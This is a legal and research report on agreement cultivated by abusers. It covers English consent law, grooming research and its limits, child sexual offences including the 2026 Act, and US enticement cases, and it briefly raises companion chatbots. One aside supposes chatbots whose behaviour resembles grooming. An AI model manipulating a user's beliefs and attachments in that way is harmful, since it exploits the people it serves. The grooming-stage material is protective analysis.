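# Agreement cultivated by an abuser: grooming law, coercive control law and relationships with AI systems

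## Consent in law, and agreement that has been cultivated

Consent is agreement that changes what another person may lawfully do. Without it, a surgeon's incision, a boxer's punch and a dinner guest's entry into a house would be legal wrongs. Judges seldom need to ask how an agreement came about, but the question becomes pressing when the person who benefits from it has spent months or years producing it by shaping the other person's beliefs, attachments or sense of the available alternatives. This report calls the result cultivated agreement.

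Two forms of abuse commonly produce cultivated agreement. Grooming is a course of conduct that builds trust and dependence in order to make abuse possible and keep it hidden. Coercive control is a pattern of domination in a personal relationship that takes away the other person's freedom, with or without violence. Legislators and judges developed the law on both with human abusers in mind. Companion chatbots, AI systems that people use for an ongoing emotional relationship, raise the newer question of whether any of that law fits a system that can also shape a user's beliefs and attachments over a long time. The law described here is mainly that of England and Wales, with Scotland, Australia, Canada and the United States for contrast.

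### What consent does

In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd describes a power that people use daily without noticing how odd it is. A person can remove a barrier to someone else's action, or put up a new one, by deciding to. In her best-known examples, which Kenneth Simons quotes in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a handshake, though the bodily movements in each pair may be identical.

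In English law, consent alone can determine whether an act between adults is a serious crime or no crime, and rape is the clearest example. Under section 1 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intentionally penetrated the other person, that the other person did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe that they did. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

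*Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* argues against a common view of consent, which it calls the Gate Opener Model. In this model, consent works like a gate and is valuable because the holder controls who comes through. The article argues that the model neglects how people come by that control, which affects the worth of their relationships with one another. Cultivated agreement is also a problem for the model, because the holder opens the gate herself, but the person who wants to come through has spent a long time influencing her.

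### The definition in section 74

Until 2003 no statute defined consent for English sexual offences. Under section 74 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person consents when he or she "agrees by choice, and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice". This definition has four distinct elements: agreement, choice, freedom and capacity.

People can go along with something without agreeing to it. The leading discussion predates the Act and is in the Court of Appeal's *R v Olugboja* (1981). Two men had tricked a 16-year-old girl into going to a bungalow, and one of them had already raped her that night when the other told her to undress. She did so because she was frightened. She did not struggle or call for help, and he made no explicit threat of violence. His counsel argued that only force, fear of force or fraud could cancel consent. The judges rejected this and held that the only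 question for the jury was whether she consented at the time. They reasoned that a person who submits does not necessarily consent, even though everyone who consents also in some sense submits.

They added guidance that matters a good deal for grooming. Where there was no threat of violence, jurors should concentrate on the complainant's state of mind immediately before the act, in the light of the events leading up to it and their effect on her. The history is therefore evidence of her state of mind at that moment. The judgment describes consent as ranging from "actual desire" to "reluctant acquiescence", so it counts reluctant acquiescence as consent. Judges in later grooming cases, however, use "acquiescence" to mean going along with something without genuinely agreeing, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on.

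The legal definition of consent centres on choice. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Rape and Sexual Offences*, the guidance used by prosecutors in England and Wales, treats agreement by choice as the crucial question once freedom and capacity are present. A jury can find that a complainant did not choose even if she never said no or otherwise showed reluctance.

In the same guidance, freedom means that the person was in a position to choose and "was not constrained in any way". Every choice has some constraint on it, so the courts have had to decide which constraints count. Need can count, as in a 2008 appeal cited by the Crown Prosecution Service about a young homeless girl who submitted to sex for money to buy food. The Court of Appeal found enough evidence that she had not consented, and disapproved of describing consent in such circumstances as "willing submission".

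Capacity means being old enough and understanding enough to make the choice. The government's explanatory note to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* gives age and mental disorder as reasons a person might lack it.

Section 74 does not include knowledge among the conditions for consent, as the barrister Paul Jarvis (2017) points out in a handout on the subject. He compares the section with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person must be competent, free and informed before acquiescence becomes consent, and finds only the first two conditions in the statute. He also quotes a more demanding standard, which rules out lies about relevant facts and manipulation "by subtle forms of conditioning". Parliament enacted nothing so explicit, so an English court that wants to take account of conditioning has to rely on the words "choice" and "freedom".

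### Four ways agreement can go wrong

Incapacity is the simplest defect in consent. A person too drunk to choose does not consent, and the Crown Prosecution Service notes, citing the 2007 case *R v Bree*, that someone can lose the capacity to consent well before losing consciousness.

A threat leaves a person able to choose but gives them something to fear if they refuse. Counsel in *Olugboja* relied on a 1961 case in which a police constable allegedly told a woman he would report her for an offence unless she had sex with him. The judge seems to have withdrawn the rape charge from the jury, apparently because the constable had not threatened force. Under the Court of Appeal's 1981 reasoning, a jury would now have to consider whether she consented or merely gave in.

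A deceived person may be willing, but because of a false belief. The recent authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v BVA* (2025). A woman accepted at trial that she may have agreed to let a man she was seeing touch her sexually while she slept. He secretly filmed the touching on his phone, and she learned of the video from the police nearly five years later. She was adamant that she would never have agreed to filming. The jury convicted him of sexual assault, and he appealed on the ground that secret filming could not, as a matter of law, cancel consent to the touching.

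He lost, but the judges applied a restrictive test. The concealed fact must be closely connected to the nature, purpose or performance of the sexual activity itself, and not merely to the "broad circumstances" around it. It is not enough that the complainant would have refused had she known the truth. The test is the same whether the defendant lied or kept quiet. Here the filming started and stopped with the touching, he held the phone close to her body, and making the video was a central purpose of what he did. The court confined its decision to those facts and accepted that in other cases filming might be only background.

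In *BVA*, the Court of Appeal also reviewed earlier decisions in which courts found that deception did not cancel consent. In one, a man had lied about having had a vasectomy. In another, decided by the Divisional Court in 2018, an undercover police officer had used a false identity in a sexual relationship with an environmental activist. She said she would never have agreed had she known who he was, but the court upheld the decision not to prosecute him.

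The fourth defect is that the abuser has cultivated the agreement. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Stuart Allen Gray* (2025), a man in his fifties convinced an isolated girl, over several years, that he was an angel and that she would die without his protection. After she moved in with him at 16, she went along with a sexual relationship that a jury later found to be rape.

### Why cultivation is the hardest

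A court that looks only at the day a groomed person says yes may find no threat. It may find no new lie either, because she took in the false beliefs long before and now holds them as her own. She may show no reluctance, and may even have made the suggestion herself. In such a case, the usual signs of defective agreement are absent because the abuser had manipulated her before that day.

The statutory aids to proof do not help much. Section 75 of the 2003 Act lists circumstances, such as violence, unlawful detention, sleep or a stupefying drug, in which a court presumes that there was no consent unless there is some evidence of it. Section 76 makes the presumption conclusive if the defendant deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act, or impersonated someone the complainant knows personally. Grooming appears in neither list. The close-connection test in *BVA* also fits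 badly, because the lies that sustain a cultivated relationship ("I love you", "nobody else will look after you") mostly concern the circumstances around the sex. Capacity is often not in doubt, so consent has to be decided on the words of section 74 alone, above all "freedom".

A complainant's own statement that she consented may not settle whether she did. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Tahir Yasin & Ors* (2026), the complainant had met the defendant when she was 14 or 15 and living in children's homes. Giving evidence as an adult, she described him as her boyfriend and accepted that she had consented every time. His counsel argued that no reasonable jury could be sure she had not consented. The judges refused him leave to appeal, pointing to the drink and drugs he had supplied and to her statement that she had felt pressure to have sex with him. They also repeated a principle from the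 leading case, *R v Ali and Ashraf* (2015), that manipulation can leave a person unaware of the difference between acquiescence and genuine agreement.

Grooming does not automatically cancel consent in English law. The Court of Appeal restated this principle in *Yasin*, and it also appears in the prosecutors' guidance. A jury may conclude from evidence of grooming that there was no real consent, but it may also hear that evidence and acquit.

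One reason not to adopt an automatic rule is that ordinary courtship also builds attachment on purpose, and adults are entitled to make choices that their friends think they were talked into. *Consent in Modern Criminal Law* adds that a court that holds one person's consent invalid is in effect ruling for everyone in similar circumstances. If the ground is incapacity, people like the complainant can then never give valid consent to that act. The ruling restricts their liberty as well as the defendant's and risks treating them with too little respect. This objection is weakest against a rule about young children and much stronger against one about adults in unequal relationships.

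### Five legal responses

Lawmakers and courts have dealt with cultivated agreement in five ways, often several at once:

- They can ignore the agreement, so that the offence is complete whether or not the other person said yes.
- They can treat it as apparent only, accepting that the person said yes but finding that this was not consent.
- They can punish the effort to win it, by making grooming an offence or a reason for a heavier sentence.
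- They can punish the pattern of control, whatever the controlled person agreed to along the way.
- They can let the person undo the agreement afterwards and recover what it cost them.

Parliament has recently strengthened two of these. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes new offences for adults who engage in penetrative sexual activity with a child under 16. Speaking for the government in the Lords in March, Baroness Levitt called apparent consent "completely irrelevant" to these offences (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Section 83 of the Act, in force since 29 June, requires courts to treat grooming as an aggravating factor when they sentence adults for a long list of sexual offences against children, even if the offender groomed a child other than the victim.

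These legal responses can overlap in a single case. Gray pleaded guilty to child sexual offences, for which the girl's agreement was no defence, and the jury convicted him of both rape and controlling or coercive behaviour.

Civil law governs whether an agreement can be undone, and it distinguishes void agreements from voidable ones. A void agreement never had any legal effect. If two people agree on the sale of a painting that, unknown to both, has already burned, there is no contract to cancel. A voidable agreement is valid until the wronged party sets it aside. An agreement obtained by undue influence, meaning the abuse of another's trust or dependence, is voidable. If a carer persuades a dependent man to sign over his house in that way, the carer becomes the owner and remains so unless the man acts. He can lose the right to act by confirming the gift once he is free of the influence,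 or by waiting too long. If the carer has meanwhile sold the house to a buyer who paid for it in good faith, the man can probably claim only money.

Sexual consent has no such middle state. Under section 74, a person either consented at the time of the act or did not. Lawyers say that grooming or deception "vitiates" consent, which wrongly suggests that consent existed and was then cancelled. A change of mind years later cannot turn a lawful act into a crime, but it can be evidence. The complainant in *Yasin* told police that she came to see what the defendant had done as wrong once she was older and had a family of her own, and the judges counted that among the material from which a jury could find that she had never properly consented. A jury decides whether a complainant consented, whatever she believes herself, whereas a voidable gift leaves the decision to the giver. The man who signed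 away his house may let the gift stand, knowing fully how the carer won him over.

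## What grooming is and how reliably it can be recognised

An English jury that hears evidence of grooming may conclude that a complainant's apparent agreement was not consent. To reason that way, jurors need to know what grooming is and how it differs from ordinary affection. Researchers have not settled either question, and most of their work concerns the sexual abuse of children.

### Competing definitions

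Police identified grooming in the early 1980s, when they noticed that people who abused children outside their own families gravitated to organisations that served children. *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming* (Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic, 2021) gives this history and reviews the definitions that followed. One of them, from *Sexual grooming of children* (Craven, Brown and Gilchrist, 2006), defines grooming as preparing the child, the important people in the child's life and the surroundings for the child's abuse. The 2006 paper distinguishes three types: grooming the child, grooming the adults around the child, and self-grooming, in which the offender justifies his conduct to himself.

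Winters and colleagues object that some older definitions mention abuse in general and omit its sexual purpose. Others omit what offenders do afterwards to keep a child silent, although secrecy is one of the main aims. The 2006 wording seems to require that the offender groom other adults too. Many offenders do this, but a parent living with the child may not need to. Several definitions also describe a deliberate plan, but Winters and colleagues say there is little evidence on how conscious offenders are of what they are doing, and that some may not recognise a sexual motive until shortly before the abuse. (This point is also relevant to chatbots whose behaviour resembles grooming.) They define grooming as a "deceptive process" that abusers use to bring about sexual contact with a minor while avoiding detection. The process may extend to family and institutions, and may continue after the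 abuse.

They also reject wording that suggests the child complied, such as a phrase about getting a child to "acquiesce". Citing a dictionary, they take the word to mean voluntary acceptance. English judges use "acquiescence" in nearly the opposite sense, for agreement that was not genuine. The disagreement is partly about words, but their worry is reasonable because many survivors already feel guilty for not having stopped the abuse.

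Grooming takes time and builds a relationship, whereas solicitation, as *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* points out, may happen once and with hardly any contact beforehand.

### The Sexual Grooming Model

*Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers* (Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor, 2020) divides in-person grooming into five stages: selecting a victim, gaining access to the child and isolating them, developing trust, desensitising the child to sexual content and touch, and maintaining the situation after the abuse. These stages describe what the abuser does. The researchers did not measure how each stage affects the child's later agreement, but much of that effect can be inferred from what the stages involve.

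Selection directs the abuser's efforts at a child who is less able to resist them, such as one who is lonely or cannot turn to a parent, but it does not itself change the child's mind. Isolation then leaves the child with fewer people to ask whether something is normal. Trust gives the child their own reasons to please the adult. Children may also mistake the attention for genuine affection and so find the manipulation harder to see, according to *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, a scoping review. Desensitisation gradually changes what the child considers normal, so the abuse may not seem like something new that they could refuse. Afterwards the abuser may persuade the child that the abuse was acceptable or that the child was responsible, and the child's earlier agreement becomes a reason to stay silent.

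Some survivors remember being willing. *All of Me Is Completely Different* reports interviews with people between four and 15 years after they experienced technology-assisted sexual abuse as minors. Some had found the sexual activity fairly positive and exciting at the time. One had appreciated the gifts and money and believed that the men she met online were offering her experiences she would otherwise miss. She realised only afterwards that they had taken advantage of her.

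To build the model, Winters and colleagues searched four databases and the reference lists of the sources they found. They narrowed 1,363 sources to 51 articles and books on in-person abuse, which yielded 77 possible grooming behaviours. They then invited the people who wrote these works to rate how relevant each behaviour and each stage was to grooming. Of the 44 they could reach, 18 completed the survey. Winters and colleagues kept the 42 behaviours that at least 14 of the 18 experts considered relevant. Each of the five stages had the support of 16 or 17 experts.

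This establishes content validity, meaning that specialists agree the list covers the concept, but it is not evidence that abusers do these things more than other adults do. Some agreement was to be expected, because the experts had written the literature from which the list came. However, they rejected 35 of the 77 behaviours, including babysitting and giving a child rides home. Winters and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether every offender goes through all five stages, or goes through them in that order.

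### Whether people notice beforehand

Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, gave 526 American undergraduates a short story about John, a teacher who coaches a boy called Robbie at baseball. In one version, John behaves as a careful coach would. In another, he hugs the players, goes with them to the bathroom and has Robbie sit on his lap. Another version adds to this second story that John was later convicted of molesting 20 children, including Robbie. Students rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that John was a child molester. Those who had read about the conviction had to ignore it and give the rating they would have given without knowing about it.

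The average rating was 17 for the careful coach, 31 for the grooming story without its ending, and 61 for the grooming story among students who knew the ending. The gap between 31 and 61 is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable after learning that it happened. The gap was about as large when John was the boy's uncle. Knowing the ending also made students more likely to name at least one of John's actions as inappropriate. Three-quarters of those who knew it did so, compared with about half of those who did not.

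The students recognised grooming to some extent, since 31 is well above 17. But 31 is still on the "not true" side of the scale, even though they attended a university that specialises in criminal justice and were asked directly whether John was a child molester. A parent watching baseball practice would not be asked that question.

*Stages of Sexual Grooming* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016) found no sign of even this limited ability. The researchers gave each of 393 students one of six stories about the same coach, John. One story contained no grooming, four contained behaviour from a single stage before the abuse, and one contained all four stages. Average ratings that John was a child molester ran from 8 to 17 and did not differ significantly between the stories. The researchers had removed some behaviours used in the first experiment, including Robbie sitting on John's lap, which was among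 the actions students had most often named as inappropriate, and had added milder ones, such as buying sweets for some players. Students in the first experiment may therefore have been reacting to one or two obvious breaches rather than to grooming as a pattern. The groups in the second experiment were also small, at 57 to 73 students each, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Hindsight can lead people to blame relatives unfairly for missing what now looks obvious, and a juror may think that the victim should have seen through it. *Affiliative and Hostile Grooming in Child Sexual Abuse Cases*, a master's thesis (Van Den Anker, 2026), tested whether mock jurors blame a child more when the grooming was kind. The 271 American participants read about a 35-year-old man who abused a girl of 13. In one version he won her trust with warmth and generosity, and in the other he isolated her, showed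 her pornography and used guilt and fear. Some participants also read an expert's explanation of grooming. Neither the type of grooming nor the expert's explanation significantly affected blame or the recommended sentence, and participants blamed the girl very little in any version. However, the man in the story had confessed to the police. The result is reassuring about cases where everyone accepts that abuse took place, but much less informative about a trial where the defence argues that an older complainant was willing.

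### Whether grooming can be measured

Bennett and O'Donohue (2014), in *The Construct of Grooming in Child Sexual Abuse*, found "problematic heterogeneity" among definitions of grooming and argued that researchers did not agree on how to distinguish it from normal contact between adults and children. They thought a good definition should include real cases, exclude innocent ones, and be precise enough to support a reliable measure. The Australian Child Abuse Royal Commission's *Grooming and child sexual abuse in institutional contexts* draws on their work and describes grooming as many separate acts that only the perpetrator's motive distinguishes from innocent behaviour. If that is right, an observer who doesn't know the motive cannot reliably recognise grooming.

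Bennett and O'Donohue's own definition avoids part of this problem. They count behaviour as grooming only if it is inappropriate in itself and serves to make abuse more likely. On their account, a stepfather who waits until a girl's mother has left the room and then gives the girl bras for her thirteenth birthday is grooming her, but a father who buys his six-year-old a swimsuit because she left hers at home is not. However, the definition excludes the attention and generosity with which much grooming begins.

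People find even this version hard to apply. In *Identifying Grooming of Children for Sexual Abuse* (Bennett and O'Donohue, 2020), 147 psychology students judged short scenarios. Before any training, they agreed with the researchers 89% of the time on whether an act was appropriate, but only 68% of the time on whether it was grooming. One group then watched a video on judging behaviour by its purpose and context, another watched a video listing warning signs of the kind found on the internet, and a third had no training. The first group did not do significantly better than the untrained group. The students who watched the warning-signs video recognised only 60% of the innocent scenarios as innocent, against 78% and 79% in the other groups, though most of their mistakes were answers of "unclear" rather than accusations of grooming.

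Estimates of how common grooming is vary with how researchers count it. Older studies estimated that 30% to 45% of child sexual abusers groomed their victims. Winters and Jeglic (2021), in *The Sexual Grooming Scale–Victim Version*, turned the 42 behaviours into a questionnaire and piloted it with 115 adult survivors, 99% of whom reported at least one behaviour. That figure means little without knowing how many people who were never abused would also report at least one.

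*Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors* (Jeglic, Winters and Johnson, 2023) compared survey responses from 411 American adults who had been sexually abused as children with those from 502 who had not. The second group answered about a man they had spent a lot of time with before they were 18, who was a relative, a friend or acquaintance, or a community figure such as a coach or teacher. Survivors reported an average of 13.7 of the 42 grooming behaviours and the second group reported 6.8, so the presence of at least one behaviour does not prove grooming. The groups differed significantly on 38 of the behaviours, but three of those were more common among people who had not been abused.

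The table shows selected odds ratios from Jeglic and colleagues. A ratio of 1 means that the groups were equally likely to report the behaviour, and a higher ratio means that survivors were more likely to report it.

| Behaviour | Survivors | Comparison group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reputation or insider status | 21% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Charming, nice or likeable | 72% | 75% | 0.9 |
| Rewards or privileges | 24% | 19% | 1.4 |
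| Giving the child attention | 58% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Activities alone with the child | 59% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Providing drugs or alcohol | 16% | 4% | 4.6 |
| Talking about his own sexual experiences | 28% | 4% | 9.3 |
| Separating the child from family and friends | 29% | 2% | 19.5 |
| "Accidental" touching | 38% | 3% | 21.6 |
| Telling the child not to tell anyone | 44% | 2% | 46.5 |

For the behaviours near the bottom of the table, these results count against the claim that only motive distinguishes grooming. For those near the top, they support Bennett and O'Donohue. The comparison also depends on the relationship. Overnight stays, for example, were no more common among survivors than among people describing a relative, but they were more common than among people describing a coach or a family friend.

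Hindsight may have inflated the differences. Survivors answered questions about what their abuser might have done to isolate them or get them used to touch, while the comparison group answered neutral questions about spending time with an adult. People who know that a man abused them may reinterpret his earlier behaviour, as the students did with John's.

### Which signs help in advance

A sign is useful for prevention only if it appears before the abuse and someone can notice it. Telling the child not to tell anyone has one of the highest odds ratios in the survey, but in the model it comes after the abuse. Sexual talk and "accidental" touching usually come earlier. Jeglic and colleagues call most behaviours of this kind readily observable, but also note that much grooming happens when the child is alone with the abuser. Often the only witness is the child, whose judgement the abuser has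 been manipulating. Separating a child from family and friends is probably the easiest sign for outsiders to see, because the family and friends are the people who lose contact.

Even a strong sign leaves a lot of doubt about whether a man is an abuser, because most adults who are close to a child are not. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 men close to a child were abusing the child, and that the survey percentages applied to all 1,000. About 29 of the abusers and 278 of the other men would arrange activities alone with the child, so fewer than one in ten of the men who did this would be abusers. About 15 abusers and 20 other men would separate the child from family and friends, so roughly four in ten of the men who did this would be abusers. That is enough to justify asking questions, but it is far from proof. Charm and gifts would hardly change the estimate, so they could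 not have identified an abuser beforehand. Once other evidence has established the abuse, they help to explain how he won the child's agreement.

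## Offences in which a minor's agreement is no defence

Grooming is hard to define and to spot in advance, so a criminal law that always required proof of it would often fail. Legislators have largely avoided this problem for minors by creating offences in which the young person's agreement makes no difference. Some of these offences depend on the young person's age, some on the adult's role, and some on the adult's attempt to win that agreement. Lawyers often call a minor's expressed willingness "assent" to distinguish it from consent.

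### Age lines

The age of consent in England and Wales is 16. An adult who touches a 15-year-old sexually commits an offence under section 9 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, however willing she was, unless he reasonably believed that she was 16 or over. If the child is under 13, neither her willingness nor his belief about her age makes a difference, and intercourse is rape under section 5.

Children's lack of maturity to choose is the usual reason for an age line, but it cannot be the whole reason, since some 15-year-olds understand sex better than some 17-year-olds do. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill European Convention on Human Rights Fifth Supplementary Memorandum* (2026) relies on harm instead, describing penetrative sex between an adult and a child under 16 as significantly harmful "regardless of the circumstances in which it takes place". If that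 is right, there is no need to assess the particular child's maturity.

Another reason to disregard a minor's agreement applies especially to grooming. If a child's assent could get an adult acquitted, the adult would gain by cultivating it. A fixed age limit removes that gain and spares the child from being asked in court whether she wanted what happened.

### The Casey recommendation and the 2026 Act

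Although the agreement of a child under 16 was no defence under section 9, it could still help a groomer by leading to a lesser charge. Section 9 has a maximum sentence of 14 years. Rape under section 1 has a maximum of life, but the prosecution must prove that the child did not consent. A prosecutor whose witness was a 14-year-old who called the man her boyfriend therefore had good reason to choose section 9.

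Baroness Louise Casey criticised this practice in her June 2025 audit of group-based child sexual exploitation for the British government. The practice was meant to avoid criminalising teenagers close in age, but she found the distinction "being used to the benefit of much older men" who had groomed children, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Treat children as children*. She recommended that an adult who has penetrative sex with a child under 16 be charged with rape. *Why is the UK Government reneging on its promise to protect kids* (2026), by the campaign group Nordic Model Now, quotes her as wanting "no excuses, no defence".

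Parliament accepted most of this. Section 81 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds three offences to the 2003 Act, as sections 8A to 8C. They are rape of a child under 16, other sexual penetration of such a child, and causing or inciting such a child to take part in penetrative activity. Only a person aged 18 or over can commit them. Each has a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and the prosecution need not prove anything about consent. Prosecutors may still choose a lesser charge, although Baroness Levitt, for the government, told the Lords that she expected them to do so very rarely (Hansard).

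Under the new offences, a reasonable mistake about age can still help the defendant if the child is 13 to 15, because the prosecution must prove that the adult did not reasonably believe she was 16 or over. In the same debate Baroness Doocey called these strict liability offences in which such a belief could not help the defendant, but that is true only if the child is under 13. Nordic Model Now objected to the rule for older children, and Levitt promised a review of how it works in practice. The rule should help groomers less than strangers, because a man who has spent months winning a girl's trust will find it hard to persuade a jury that he never learned her age.

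The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April, but section 81 did not take effect then, and in August the official text still gave no start date. Powell's November notice, *MOJ circular*, lists four other sections that had come into force but not section 81, though ministers could have started it by a separate order. The new offences will not apply to earlier conduct, so prosecutors will still have to choose between section 1 and section 9 for older cases.

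The Act's other change, which makes grooming an aggravating factor in sentencing, is already in force. It also applies when somebody else did the grooming, if the offender knew about it or could reasonably be expected to have known. It can therefore apply to group exploitation, where one man may befriend a girl and others abuse her. The section does not define grooming, so judges will have to decide what counts, and researchers disagree about that. Judges have an easier task than parents or teachers, because by sentencing the court already knows that the offender committed a sexual offence.

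### Positions of trust

A person can consent to sex at 16, but not with every adult. Sections 16 to 19 of the 2003 Act make it an offence for an adult in a position of trust to engage in sexual activity with a person under 18 in their charge, to cause or incite such activity, to engage in it in the young person's presence, or to make the young person watch it. The original list of positions covers people who look after under-18s in places such as schools, hospitals, care homes and young offender institutions. The maximum sentence is five years under section 16, compared with 14 under section 9, presumably because a 17-year-old could lawfully have agreed to sex with almost anyone else.

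The adult's role matters for two reasons. A teacher can affect a pupil's marks and references, so the pupil may have something to lose by refusing. Teachers are also supposed to give attention and encouragement and to earn trust, which makes the early stages of grooming very hard to tell apart from good teaching. The prosecution does not have to show that the pupil felt unable to refuse or that the teacher used the role to win the pupil over, and a teacher who never used it that way is still guilty.

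For years the list of positions of trust left out sports coaches and religious leaders. The *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* added section 22A, which has been in force since June 2022. It covers an adult who knowingly and regularly coaches, teaches, trains, supervises or instructs the young person in a sport or a religion. As enacted, it does not cover a private piano teacher, who may have as much influence over a pupil, though ministers can add activities by regulation. It also exempts a lawful sexual relationship that existed before the position of trust arose, so an 18-year-old in such a relationship with a 17-year-old does not become an offender if she joins the team he coaches.

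### Offences committed before any sexual contact

Section 15 of the 2003 Act is titled "Meeting a child following sexual grooming etc.", but the prosecution does not have to prove grooming. An adult must have met or communicated with a child under 16 at least once. He must then meet her, arrange to meet her or set out to do so, or she must set out to meet him. His intention to commit a sexual offence against her during or after the meeting makes this a crime. The earlier contact can appear entirely innocent. The Australian royal commission thought that only motive distinguishes grooming from innocent behaviour, and section 15 deals with that difficulty by requiring proof of the adult's intention, for which his messages will often be the best evidence.

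Section 15A, in force since 2017, does not require any plan to meet. An adult commits this offence if, for his own sexual gratification, he sends a child under 16 a sexual message or one intended to get a sexual message back. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten under section 15. Under both sections it makes no difference whether the child welcomed the contact, but an adult who reasonably believed the child was 16 or over is not guilty. Neither section applies to an adult who spends months building a child's trust but sends nothing sexual and arranges no meeting.

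### Assent in American federal law

A US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2422(b), makes it a crime to use the mail, the internet or another means of interstate commerce to knowingly persuade, induce, entice or coerce a person under 18 to engage in prostitution or unlawful sexual activity. The penalty is ten years to life in prison, even for an attempt. Sexual activity other than prostitution counts only if a person could be criminally charged for it, so the age of consent in the relevant state still matters.

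Under English age limits, a minor's assent is irrelevant, whereas the American offence is trying to obtain that assent. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the American offence in Judge Pryor's majority opinion in *United States of America v. Van Buren Lee* (2010). Lee, who lived in Georgia, spent about six months in contact with a postal inspector posing as the mother of two young girls in California. He discussed a visit but never bought a ticket or set a date. He argued that the government had to prove he intended to travel to California for sex.

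Pryor disagreed. The government had to prove that Lee intended to cause the girls to assent and took a substantial step towards doing so. Quoting a 2007 decision of the First Circuit, Pryor described the crime as "an intentional attempt to achieve a mental state", namely a minor's assent. Whether sex would have followed did not matter. Lee had promised the girls gifts, asked how they responded to an explicit photograph he had sent, and suggested meeting them at home first so that they would feel comfortable. The majority thought that much of this conduct supported a finding that he had groomed the girls, although they did not exist and he had communicated only with their supposed mother.

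Judge Martin dissented on this charge. She read an earlier decision of the same court as requiring a step towards the sexual activity itself, and Lee had never left Georgia. She also pointed out that the trial judge had told jurors to look for a substantial step towards "bringing about and engaging in the sexual activity". In her view, the majority was upholding the conviction on a different ground from the one put to the jury. Pryor replied that the instruction, read in context, was accurate. The majority has the better argument on the meaning of the statute, since to persuade or entice someone is to influence their mind. Martin's point about the jury is harder to answer, because a correct reading of the statute does not establish what these jurors found.

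The Ninth Circuit went at least as far in Judge O'Scannlain's opinion in *United States v. Michael McCarron* (2022). McCarron, a 32-year-old civilian employee of the Navy on temporary duty in Guam, exchanged emails for about a month with an agent posing as a 13-year-old girl. He stopped writing when he first learned her age, but wrote again two hours later. He then flattered her, offered to teach her about sex and gave her his hotel room number. He asked for her address but never went to meet her, and on appeal he said he had never planned to.

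The court held that McCarron did not need to be nearby or to travel, because he was charged with attempting to obtain a minor's assent. Under *Goetzke*, a 2007 Ninth Circuit precedent, a defendant has done enough to be guilty of an attempt if he starts a conversation with a minor, describes the sexual acts he would like to perform and proposes a meeting to perform them. Judge O'Scannlain held that McCarron's proposals were enough "even if purely hypothetical".

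McCarron relied on *Gladish* (2008), in which the Seventh Circuit overturned a conviction based on explicit talk. Judge O'Scannlain distinguished that case because Gladish had neither offered to travel nor invited the girl to meet him. He added that if *Gladish* requires an intention to have sex, the Ninth Circuit does not follow it. American courts agree that a defendant can be convicted even if no sex follows, but they have not settled how much talk amounts to an attempt.

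McCarron had also told the supposed girl that she would set the pace and that he would do nothing she did not want. Such assurances would tend to show respect for the other person's choice if both people were adults, but here they were part of the evidence that he was trying to persuade a child.

### Children who were supposedly willing already

A defendant charged with attempting to obtain a child's assent may argue that he did not need to obtain it because the child had already agreed. The defendant in *United States of America v. Robert Hosler*, a 2020 Seventh Circuit case, tried this argument. A detective posing as a mother had offered him her 12-year-old daughter for money, and Hosler argued that the girl's "mind was already made up" and that he had merely responded.

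The judges upheld his conviction because of what he had done, and did not rule that a child's earlier willingness could never matter. He had bought the girl a princess dress and asked how she reacted when she heard about it. After hearing that she disliked obese men, he assured her mother that he was not obese. He had also written, "I want her to want this." A trial judge could reasonably conclude that he was trying to win the girl's favour. A defendant who made no such effort might still be able to argue that the child was already willing.

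In *United States v. Johnathon Caudill* (2013), a Fifth Circuit case, Caudill answered an undercover officer's advertisement offering two girls, whom the officer later said were 11 and 13, and agreed to pay $100. He sent the girls no gifts or messages and did not ask the officer to pass anything on. He argued that, as far as he knew, they had already assented. Judge Owen replied that even if the girls could assent to sexual activity in general, they could not assent to it with Caudill until they knew that he existed and what he wanted. Owen reasoned that either he would have to persuade them when he arrived, or he was relying on the adult to do it for him.

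This treats assent as specific to a person, just as an adult's consent to sex with one man is not consent to sex with another. It defeats the defence whenever the child has never heard of the defendant. It does not cover a child who knows him well and suggests sex herself, which can easily happen after long grooming. Prosecutors could then argue that the months of grooming were the persuasion, or charge him with the sexual activity itself, for which her willingness is no defence. Hosler was also convicted of travelling between states for illegal sex, and he did not appeal that conviction.

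### Couples close in age, and the day after a birthday

The table shows how the English rules apply to a male who has intercourse with a willing girl whose age he knows, where there is no family tie or payment between them.

| His age | Her age | Offence | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13 | Section 13 | 5 years |
| 17 | 15 | Section 13 | 5 years |
| 18 | 15 | Section 9, or section 8A once in force | 14 years, or life |
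| 50 | 15, on the eve of her 16th birthday | Section 9, or section 8A once in force | 14 years, or life |
| 50 | 16 | None | None |
| 50, and her regular football coach | 16 | Section 16 | 5 years |

Section 13 covers child sex offences by people under 18. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice say its maximum sentence is lower because the age gap, and therefore the harm, is likely to be smaller. But the maximum depends on the defendant's age, not the age gap. A boy a few days short of 18 who has sex with a girl of 13 faces at most five years. For an 18-year-old whose girlfriend is almost 16, the new maximum is life, even if they had been together since both were at school. When Conservative peers proposed a similar offence in November 2025, they said it needed no exemption for young couples because it applied only to adults (Hansard). That protects couples who are both under 18, but not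 an 18-year-old with a 15-year-old girlfriend. The government has promised to consult on close-in-age relationships.

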